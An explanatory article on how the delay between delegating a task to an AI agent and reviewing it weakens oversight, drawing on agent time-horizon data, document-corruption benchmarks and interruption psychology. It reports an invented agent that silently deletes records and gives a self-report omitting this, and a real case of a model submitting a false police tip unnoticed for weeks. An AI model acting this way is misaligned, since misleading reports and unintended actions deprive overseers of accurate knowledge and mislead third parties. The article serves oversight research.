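# How the Delay Between Delegating a Task to an AI Agent and Reviewing It Affects Oversight

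## What is the delay between delegation and review, and how long has it become?

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People use agents for programming, data analysis, document editing and online research. To delegate a task, a person states a goal, perhaps sets some limits, and leaves the choice of steps to the agent. The person later reviews the result and decides whether to accept it, correct it or throw it away. The review delay is the time between assigning the task and checking what the agent did. It barely exists with a chatbot, since the user reads each answer as it arrives, but with an agent it can last minutes, hours or days, and the user usually spends it on something else.

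It is hard to tell whether the delay itself makes review worse, because someone who returns after an agent's long run has been away for a while and also has a lot of unseen work to check. Either alone could cause them to miss an error.

### An analysis left overnight

In an invented example, a hospital analyst gives an agent 10,000 records of discharged patients at six in the evening and goes home. The analyst wants to know what share of patients return within a month, which wards have the highest share, and how many beds returning patients will need next winter. In 2,000 of the records, at least one column is empty, mostly because the patient came through the emergency department at a busy hour. At step 12 of 400, the agent deletes every record with a gap, a common way to get a statistics program to run. Of the 8,000 patients with complete records, 800 (10%) returned within a month, compared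 with 600 (30%) of the 2,000 whose records the agent deleted. The agent therefore reports a share of 10%, when the true share is 1,400 in 10,000, or 14%.

In the morning the analyst can review the run at different levels of detail. The trajectory is the full ordered record of the agent's actions and their results, and it includes the deletion. The trace is the part of the trajectory that the interface shows, often condensed; here it might read "cleaned the data". The self-report is the agent's closing message about its own work, and this one gives the 10%, the ranking and the forecast but omits the missing records. The analyst set no checkpoints, which are points in a run where the agent stops, or someone stops it, so that a person can check it.

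Before judging the forecast, the analyst has to work out exactly what the question was, what the agent decided along the way, and what state the files are in now. This work is context reconstruction. Its aim is situation awareness, a term from research on pilots and plant operators for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. An analyst who had watched the run would at least have had a chance of situation awareness at step 12.

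### What grows along with the delay

Four things usually increase together when an agent runs for longer, and the word "delay" covers all of them.

Elapsed time is the number of hours between delegation and review. Suppose the agent had finished at ten past six and the analyst had not reviewed the result until nine the next morning. The analyst would have had nearly fifteen hours to forget the details of the request, but only ten minutes of agent work to check.

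Unobserved work is the set of steps and decisions the agent has taken since a person last checked it. A lot of it can build up in a short time, because agents work fast and a person can run several at once. Keeping a note of the original goal on screen would help an analyst who has forgotten it, but would do little to help them review 400 unread steps.

Reviewers also differ in what they do between delegating and reviewing. An analyst who spent the evening on a similar table from another hospital may confuse the two tables and take longer to resume the work than one who slept and took in no competing material. Psychologists measure this delay as resumption lag, the time between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful action on it.

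Finally, the world keeps changing during the delay. The records office might have filled in half of the empty columns at midnight, or a colleague might have changed the shared code the analysis depends on. The agent's result could then be out of date by the time it arrives, even if every step was sound when the agent took it.

An experiment that compares a ten-minute run with a ten-hour run changes all four at once, so any of them could explain a drop in caught errors. People who have been watching automation, or ignoring it, instead of doing the task are also worse at detecting problems and slower to take over. The cause of this out-of-the-loop problem is similarly unclear, since both time away and never having done the work may contribute.

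### How long the runs are

The best-known figures on how much agents can do alone come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon measure is the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in early 2026, gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was already wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

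Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it increases tenfold in a year.

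The growth trend is more certain than the estimate of five working days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if the human times are off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn five working days into about two, or into more than eleven. An extra hour of human time also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian fitted results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

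These horizons measure how long a person would need to do the work, and an agent may finish it in far less time. They therefore give overseers a rough measure of how much work goes unobserved, but a poor measure of elapsed time. Clock times have to come from researchers who have timed their own runs or from Anthropic's usage data. If an agent does a week of human work in an hour or two, the reviewer has had little time to forget anything but still has a week's worth of work to check.

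The horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, so a model fails about half the time on tasks at the edge of its horizon, and somebody has to find out which attempts failed. That may be easy where a program can test the result. It is harder where success takes judgment, and models are also weaker at those tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two strongest of November 2026, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its employees.

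### Review as the slow step

Agents' output has grown faster than people's capacity to read it. The clearest recent numbers come from software, where a developer submits changes as a "pull request" and a colleague checks them before they join the shared code. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said the requests had grown in size. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

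According to 82% of respondents, developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change might affect, which is a problem of reconstructing context more than of reading speed.

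CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in the finding that review is the bottleneck. The answers are also opinions, and nobody counted missed errors or recorded how long the changes had waited. Still, respondents reported more and larger changes with too little context. That problem arises because nobody watched the agent work, so it would remain even if every reviewer started as soon as the agent stopped.

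### Errors that later steps build on

Even if the hospital analyst forgot nothing and never missed an error, checking late would leave more to repair than checking early. Just after step 12, the analyst can fix the deletion by changing one command. By morning, up to 388 further steps may depend on it. The analyst then has to recompute the return rate, rank the wards again and redo the forecast, which puts returning patients at 100 per 1,000 discharges when the correct figure is 140. If the agent has already mailed the forecast to the staffing office, correcting the files won't undo that.

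Three Microsoft researchers have measured how damage builds up when nobody intervenes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), built a test named DELEGATE-52, with 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, among them accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task in it has an inverse. A model might split an organisation's ledger into one file per type of expense, and then merge the files back into a single ledger in order of date. A perfect model would end up with the original, so the researchers could score the result without writing a correct answer by hand. For each field they wrote a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts (for a recipe: the ingredients with their quantities, the steps, the tips) and compares the parts before and after:

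$$RS@k(s) = sim(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Here $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version returned after $k$ interactions ($k/2$ round trips), and the score runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100%. The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each round trip started from the previous one's output, and nobody corrected the document in between.

All 19 models lost content. The three strongest did as follows:

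| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports that the loss for strong models was roughly 19 to 34% over 20 delegated iterations, except in Python code, where it averaged less than 1%.

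A critical failure, in the last column, is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Such failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Although the averages decline smoothly, a model returns a document almost intact several times in a row and then ruins a good part of it in one round trip. With Claude 4.6 Opus, 13.7% of runs contained a critical failure after two interactions, and about half did after twenty. Weaker models tended to delete content, while the damage from stronger models was mostly corruption, meaning content that is still there but wrong. A reviewer skimming the final document would probably notice a missing page sooner than a wrong quantity.

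The paper describes the errors as compounding, and they do accumulate, but on average they don't accelerate. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have finished at about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%. This may be partly because some kinds of document, especially Python files, hardly degrade and so raise the average.

DELEGATE-52 varies only one part of the delay, the number of unchecked steps. It includes no waiting time and no human reviewer, so it is evidence of what a late reviewer could find, but not of whether they would find it. Microsoft's researchers add that the benchmark is a stress test, which does not measure whether users got what they needed and leaves out the verification loops and specialised tools of commercial systems. When they gave four models simple tools for running code and editing files, the models did slightly worse than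 without them. The tested models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been quick, with 16 months separating GPT 4o, which ended at 14.7%, from GPT 5.4.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In one 2026 case, the delay lasted more than two months. Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing when it had none, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude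 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the model submitted it. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) dates the tip to 28 July, which would make the delay 62 days. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its report two days later.

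The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. When they searched their records, they found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

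Nobody looked at that part of the trajectory for ten weeks. Forgetting explains little of this failure, because the submission was a single short form and the logs contained a record of it all along. Luck, or a good spam filter, kept detectives from spending those weeks on an invented witness.

### Measuring a review

To say that a delay makes review worse, one needs a measure of "worse". The most direct is the share of errors caught, or hit rate: the errors a reviewer flags, divided by all the errors that are there. An experimenter can compute it only by knowing where the errors are, usually from having planted them. It means little alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, the standard statistics for such judgments, combines the two into a sensitivity score:

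$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms scores about 1.7. Another, with 90% hits and 40% false alarms, scores about 1.5. The second catches more errors and is nonetheless worse at telling bad work from good; such a reviewer is simply more suspicious. A long wait could make people more suspicious, or less, without touching their ability to tell the difference, and a study that reports only hits would mistake the one for the other.

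Review time and reviewers' confidence should be recorded alongside these numbers. A reviewer who returns after a day may catch just as many errors but take twice as long. The hospital analyst who approves the 10% without much confidence may ask a colleague to check it, while one who feels certain sends the forecast on. Ordinary workplaces seldom collect any of this. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that get past review into production, and 24% said they keep no review metrics.

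## Does a longer wait make a reviewer miss more errors?

Psychologists have studied time away from a task mostly by interrupting people. A volunteer works through a procedure on a computer, the screen switches to something else for between a few seconds and a minute, and then the procedure returns. After longer interruptions, people usually take longer to restart, and in several experiments they also choose the wrong next step more often. This gives some reason to worry about long review delays, but the volunteers were resuming their own work, while someone reviewing an agent's run is judging work they didn't do. Whether the findings apply to reviewers depends on what people lose while they are away.

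### How a goal fades from memory

The most influential account is the memory-for-goals model, which Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, tested on data from a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. A goal here is a person's mental representation of something they intend to do. Many earlier theories kept goals on a "stack", like plates: finishing the top one uncovers the next, perfectly preserved. Altmann and Trafton dropped the stack and treated goals as ordinary memories, which fade and get in each other's way. Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. A goal's activation is

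$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and $T$ is the time in seconds since they formed it.

The formula simplifies one from ACT-R, a general computer model of cognition. In ACT-R, each retrieval leaves a trace whose strength is inversely proportional to the square root of its age. The combined strength of $n$ traces spread evenly over $T$ seconds is about $2n/\sqrt{T}$. Altmann and Trafton take the logarithm and leave out the 2, because it would add the same amount for every goal and so wouldn't change which goal is strongest.

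If a person doesn't retrieve the goal, each doubling of $T$ lowers $m$ by about 0.35, which is half the natural logarithm of 2. The drop is the same whether $T$ goes from ten seconds to twenty or from eight hours to sixteen, so a goal fades fast at first and very slowly later.

Altmann and Trafton assume that a person who does nothing else can retrieve a goal ten times a second. Suppose the hospital analyst spends two seconds fixing the request in mind, which makes $n$ equal to 20, and then never thinks of it again:

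| Time since forming the goal | Activation $m$ |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.6 |
| 1 minute | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | −1.1 |
| 15 hours | −2.5 |

At the model's default setting, a person can't retrieve a goal whose activation is below zero unless something brings it back. In this example, activation falls below zero after 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. That figure isn't a literal estimate, because a new goal came up about every seven seconds in the Tower of Hanoi data, and an analyst who has worked on returning patients all afternoon has retrieved that goal far more than the example's twenty times.

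In the model, a goal fades over time and also competes with other goals for retrieval. Suppose the analyst sends a similar request about another hospital at seven, an hour after the first, and gives both the same attention. A minute later, the newer goal's activation is higher by about 2.1. By nine the next morning, the goals are 15 and 14 hours old, and the difference has shrunk to 0.03. Because the model adds random noise to every goal's activation, either goal is now almost equally likely to come to mind first. The analyst may therefore mix up two tables in the morning that were easy to keep straight the evening before.

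A cue can bring a faded goal back to mind ahead of competing goals. The cue can be an object on the screen or a thought, but the person must have had it in mind together with the goal before leaving, and must notice it again on returning. It works better if it is linked to few other goals. The request that the analyst typed is a good cue, since they wrote it with the goal in mind. The agent's new tables and charts can show the analyst what the agent did, but they are poor cues because they didn't exist when the analyst left and so have no link to what the analyst was thinking at six.

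*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) found that the step people had just left stayed active through an interruption, as it should if goals fade gradually. Volunteers sorted digits by colour, by size, or into odd and even, taking these steps in a fixed order. After an interruption, they did better when they came back to the step they had just left than when they came back to a different one. They should have done worse if, as a rival explanation holds, people actively suppress a task when they leave it and have to undo the suppression later.

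### Interruptions of up to a minute

According to the model, longer interruptions should be more disruptive, but for years experiments failed to find this. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, recount that Gillie and Broadbent, in 1989, interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds in one experiment and for 2.75 minutes in another. Neither interruption made the players perform worse, and Gillie and Broadbent concluded that length alone was not the critical factor. Monk and colleagues explained such results in two ways. Most researchers had measured performance on the whole task, which can hide a slow restart. And if a goal fades mainly in the first seconds, interruptions of half a minute and three minutes should have much the same effect. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) used shorter interruptions and timed the first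 move after each. People took longer to resume a puzzle after 18 seconds than after 6.

Monk and colleagues had students programme a simulated video recorder with the mouse, entering a show's start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder vanished and the students had to follow a jittery aeroplane with the pointer instead. In the first experiment, students who were left alone took 0.95 seconds between clicks, while the first click after an interruption took 1.55. The second experiment, with usable data from eleven students, varied the interruption from 3 to 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the average resumption lags almost perfectly:

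$$\text{lag in milliseconds} = 1032 + 189.4\,\ln(\text{seconds away})$$

| Seconds away | Resumption lag on the fitted curve | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.24 s | 2% |
| 8 | 1.43 s | 6% |
| 13 | 1.52 s | 5% |
| 23 | 1.63 s | 9% |
| 38 | 1.72 s | 10% |
| 58 | 1.80 s | 10% |

The effect levels off in practice. Monk and colleagues place the start of the flattening between 13 and 23 seconds, and the lags after 38 and 58 seconds did not differ reliably. The logarithmic curve never becomes completely flat, though, and each doubling of the absence adds about 0.13 seconds. Extending the curve to fifteen hours gives a lag of 3.1 seconds. That is far beyond the data, and Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions past one minute. As a rough guide to scale, however, it suggests that the passing of time alone would slow a reviewer very little if they only had to find the next button. The students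 also had the details of the show on a card beside the monitor throughout, so they never had to remember what they were trying to record.

The error rate rose from 2% to 10% as interruptions got longer, but with so few students, the only reliable differences were between the shortest interruption and the two longest.

What people do during the gap matters at least as much as its length. In a third experiment, Monk and colleagues gave some of their 36 students a blank screen during interruptions, some the aeroplane task, and some a stream of spoken letters to compare from memory. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each extra second away added 11 milliseconds to the lag with a blank screen and 39 with the letters. Monk and colleagues' explanation is that students could keep thinking about the recorder while looking at a blank screen but not while comparing letters.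 In *Effects of Complexity and Similarity of an Interruption Task on Resilience Toward Interruptions*, Radović and Manzey (2022) likewise found slower restarts and more errors after complex interruptions than after simple ones. They found no clear sign that verbal interruptions disturb a verbal task more than spatial interruptions do, though they had expected this. They did find a hint that an interruption is more disruptive when it, like the main task, involves keeping things in order.

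The evidence that an interruption's length itself matters is a little less uniform than Monk's curve suggests. *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, a newer experiment, found only a non-significant trend towards more disruption after the longer interruption, though its sample was too small to detect any but large effects.

### The mistakes people make when they return

For oversight, whether people make errors, and which kinds, matters more than how slowly they restart. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, designed a task that separates two kinds of error. Each letter of the word UNRAVEL stands for a question about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, the student says whether a character is underlined or italic; for N, whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it; for R, whether a character is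 red or yellow. Students answer the questions in the order of the letters and start again after L. A student who loses their place and answers the wrong question makes a sequence error. The other kind of error is a wrong answer to the right question.

Three hundred students did the task, and about every six questions they had to stop and type a few characters. On the first question after interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds, 5.8% of answers were sequence errors, compared with 1.8% later in the run. After interruptions of 2.8 seconds, the rate was 4.3%, compared with 2.0% later. The effect was gone by the second question. The rate of wrong answers to the right question did not change.

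Fading memory can't fully explain the effect of the shorter interruptions. They lasted about as long as answering one question, so the students had to remember their place for no longer than they normally did between steps. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step normally brings the next to mind, and that looking away interrupts this process. If so, part of the disruption comes from leaving the task at all. Anyone who hands a task to an agent and turns to something else would face it, whether they come back in ten minutes or the next morning.

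Longer interruptions led to more errors and slower resumption in an eight-step German version of the task. Radović and Manzey (2019), in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task*, interrupted 65 people for either 6 or 30 seconds with a memory test. Sequence errors rose from 6.8% after short interruptions to 22.3% after long ones, and the time to resume rose from 2.0 to 3.7 seconds. Without interruptions, people made sequence errors about 1 or 2% of the time. The 24 extra seconds more than tripled the sequence errors, a much steeper rise than in the video recorder experiment. Again, the extra errors came from people losing their place. Wrong answers to the right question stayed below 3% and varied so little that Radović and Manzey didn't test them statistically.

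This difference matters for review because a person who opens a finished run has no place in it to lose. They have to decide whether a deletion, a number or a chart is acceptable, which is closer to answering a question than to remembering which question comes next. In these experiments, interruption did not impair people's ability to answer, but the questions were easy. The UNRAVEL students could tell whether a character was red without knowing why it mattered, and they had the rules on a sheet of paper beside them. A reviewer has to know what an analysis is for to judge whether deleting 2,000 patients from it is acceptable.

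*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* comes closer to testing that kind of judgment. It studied people who were interrupted while gathering information for a decision. Afterwards they went on gathering it in the same way, and their final choices were no worse overall. They seem to have remembered part of what they had read before the interruption and combined it with what they read later. This is evidence against the idea that a break damages judgment, but it is a limited guide to delegation because these people had seen the early information themselves.

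### When the task moves on during the absence

Unlike the students' video recorder, an agent keeps working while its user is away. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021) used a task that also keeps changing. Its 110 participants watched twelve slowly moving dots, five red and seven black, for 15 to 25 seconds. All the dots then turned black, and the participants had to point out the five that had been red. On most trials, before they answered, arithmetic problems covered the screen for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving.

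People identified fewer dots and took longer to start as the interruption got longer. After a 30-second interruption, they identified an average of 2.53 of the five dots, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

Labonté and Vachon also tested everyone's working memory and visual search, the latter by having them look for one letter among similar ones. People with better working memory identified more dots after interruptions of every length. People who were better at visual search were not more accurate, but they resumed the task faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds. They conclude that people rely on memory after an interruption of any length, and after a long one also have to rebuild their picture of the scene by looking at it. An agent's user does something similar, on a much larger scale, when reconstructing the context of a run.

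As a test of delay, however, the experiment has the same problem as comparing a ten-minute run with a ten-hour one. A dot moved roughly half to one and a quarter times its own width in 5 seconds, and three to seven and a half times in 30 seconds. Longer absences therefore gave participants more time to forget and also hid more movement, and either could have made their answers worse. The dots also left no record of their movement. With a recording of the hidden 30 seconds, participants could have found all five red dots after any absence, if they had the patience to watch it. A reviewer has such a recording in the agent's trajectory, though it contains hundreds of steps.

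### Gaps of hours and days

Laboratory interruptions don't last overnight, so the better evidence on realistic gaps comes from people at work. Programmers are convenient to study because their editors can log what they do. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers and surveyed 414. Programmers started editing code within a minute of returning in only 10% of the sessions, and they started editing without first looking at other places in the code in only 7%.

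A minute is more than thirty times the longest average lag in Monk's experiment. But the programmers had to recover far more than which button to press next, and they did it by reading as well as remembering, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to their longer absence. The logs also can't show how much of that first minute was necessary, or whether programmers who started quickly made more mistakes. They show that people returning to real work, even their own, expect to have to look around first.

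Over weeks and months, programmers lose familiarity with code they wrote themselves. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) asked 60 open-source developers how well they still knew particular files, and compared the answers with records of who had changed each file and when. They found that the classic forgetting curve, steep at first and then flatter, only partly describes how developers forget code. The developers rated their own familiarity, and the researchers did not test whether those who felt they had forgotten a file would miss more errors in it, so the study doesn't settle whether a manager should review an agent's code today or next week.

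People can also forget to come back at all. Hirsch and colleagues list this among the well-known effects of interruption, and psychologists study it as prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the memory-for-goals model to cover it. Forgetting to return to a delegated task lengthens the delay before review. An analyst who means to check the forecast before the staffing meeting, but remembers only once the meeting has started, will review it badly or not at all, even if they remember the request clearly. A message from the agent that it has finished solves part of this problem, as long as it arrives when the analyst can act on it.

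### When time away helps

Writers have long been advised to put a draft away for a while before correcting it. Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this idea in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*. Students found fewer errors in essays they had recently written than in essays by other people, and a two-week gap reduced this disadvantage. A likely reason is that writers know what the next words should be, and see those words whether or not they are on the page. As they forget the text, they have to read what is actually there, so they find more of the errors.

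The delay helps people who know the text too well, so an overnight run doesn't improve review by someone who delegated the work and walked away. They don't know the work at all, like the student reading another person's essay. A night's sleep might help someone who sat beside the agent for three hours, approving each step, and now finds the deletion at step 12 natural.

The delegator does bring one kind of familiarity to the review, an expectation of the answer. If the analyst had guessed at six that about one patient in ten returns, the agent's 10% will look right, and they may not ask how many records went into it. A longer wait might weaken the influence of that guess. The proofreading experiments don't test this, since an expectation about a result may well last longer than the memory of a sentence.

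Breaks can also help people who have been checking for too long. Attention to a monotonous task drops over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Altmann and colleagues cite Ariga and Lleras, who argued in 2011 that people become habituated to such a task and that an interruption forces them to take it up afresh. Monk and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which interruptions improved simple decisions and harmed complex ones. Because both findings are about pauses in work already under way, they are a good argument for taking breaks while reading a 400-step run but a rather weak one for waiting until the next day to start.

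### What a delegator can forget

In the memory-for-goals formula, $n$ counts how often a person has retrieved something. The analyst never saw step 12 of the agent's run, so $n$ is zero for that step. There is no memory of it to fade, so no value of $T$ can make the analyst's recall worse. The studies of interruption did not test this gap in knowledge, because every volunteer had done the earlier steps personally.

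The analyst can forget their own side of the task: the question, the limits they set, and the reasons for both. They can recover most of the question by rereading what they typed, but the parts they never wrote down are more at risk. Suppose that at six the analyst had just noticed that many emergency patients had empty columns, and thought it too obvious to mention. If they had forgotten this by morning, "cleaned the data" would mean very little to them, when it would otherwise have alarmed them. The delay would then have caused them to miss an error, even with the original request on the screen.

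Long-standing knowledge fades much less overnight. If the analyst has known for ten years that emergency records have gaps, one more night lowers the activation of that knowledge by less than 0.0001, according to the formula. So an expert reviewing familiar material probably loses little by waiting until morning. Someone who learned the relevant facts that afternoon, from a colleague or a first look at the data, could forget more and has better reason to write them down before leaving.

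None of these experiments measured the effect directly by having people review an AI agent's work after waits of different lengths, so all this is inference from other kinds of tasks. A researcher could plant errors in a finished run and have half the reviewers check it ten minutes after writing the request and the other half the next morning. Each half would need some reviewers with a run of 20 steps and some with a run of 400, to separate the effect of elapsed time from that of unobserved work. Hiding the original request from some reviewers would help show whether forgetting is to blame. If the morning group did worse only when it couldn't see the request, an on-screen reminder would be enough to fix the problem.

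An experiment to answer this question would have to be much larger than those on interruption. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 70% and 60%, it would need about 360 judgments of planted errors in each condition. It would need more if each reviewer made several judgments, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The runs would also need plenty of correct steps, so that the researcher could count false alarms as well as hits.

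## What has research on supervising machines after an absence found?

The volunteers in the interruption experiments had done the earlier steps of the task themselves, whereas a pilot on autopilot, a control-room operator or someone watching a film in an automated car must at some point judge or take over work that a machine has been doing. Engineers and psychologists have studied this out-of-the-loop problem for more than forty years. Few of their experiments vary only how long the person was away, so it takes care to work out what they imply about a late review.

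### Operators who came in early

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators keep in mind the current readings, their predictions about the process, and the decisions they have already made about it, and this knowledge takes time to build up. When automation fails and operators have to step in quickly, they don't have that time and must act with very little of this knowledge.

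Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave people the jobs that nobody could work out how to automate. One of those jobs is rescuing the plant when the automation breaks down, which operators seldom get to practise. People build up knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, and it becomes harder to retrieve when they rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The hospital analyst may know to ask about empty columns because they have cleaned hundreds of tables themselves, but a successor who has always delegated the cleaning might not know to ask.

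Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller opens a valve a little further every hour to offset a growing leak, the operator sees a normal pressure reading until the valve can open no further. The deletion in the hospital example had a similar effect, since the finished forecast looked as if the run had gone without problems.

Bainbridge doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it made them. A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. That makes little sense if the computer is there because human judgment wasn't good enough. If operators do have to check the details, Bainbridge argued, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

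### Present but out of the loop

Bainbridge argued from experience in industry and from other people's research. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in an experiment. Volunteers made decisions in a simulated car navigation task, with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Depending on the group, the system gave no help, recommended a choice, acted once the volunteer agreed, acted unless the volunteer objected, or did everything itself. Then the system failed and the volunteers had to decide unaided.

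Volunteers with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand, although they perceived the basic facts about as well. Intermediate levels of automation reduced understanding less. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people who watch a program choose a route don't need to work out what the facts mean, as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

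None of these volunteers had left the room, so at least part of the out-of-the-loop problem arises without any absence. If this carries over to AI agents, an analyst who watched the agent all evening would still understand the analysis less well than one who had done it. But the harm measured in the experiment was mainly slower decisions, and a reviewer with a whole morning has time to decide slowly.

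Endsley studied the question again with Kaber in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a control task that kept changing. Automation that carried out actions for people helped them most in normal operation, but it also made recovery harder when it failed.

### How much the machine does

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The more of a task automation does, the better the results should be while it works, and the worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within one stage. The stages are collecting information, analysing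 it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated those ranks with people's results. The correlation, which can range from −1 to +1, averaged +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to take over, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as ties, so these figures measure how consistent the direction of the effect was across experiments, and a small effect could produce a large correlation.

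The trade-off was steepest in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although apparently only two of the six measured the latter. An AI agent goes well beyond this boundary because it chooses hundreds of actions and also carries them out.

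Jamieson and Skraaning, who work with nuclear plant operators, doubt that any of this applies to experts. In their first critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four showed no consistent pattern. In their second, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reanalysed an experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. They reported that with more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

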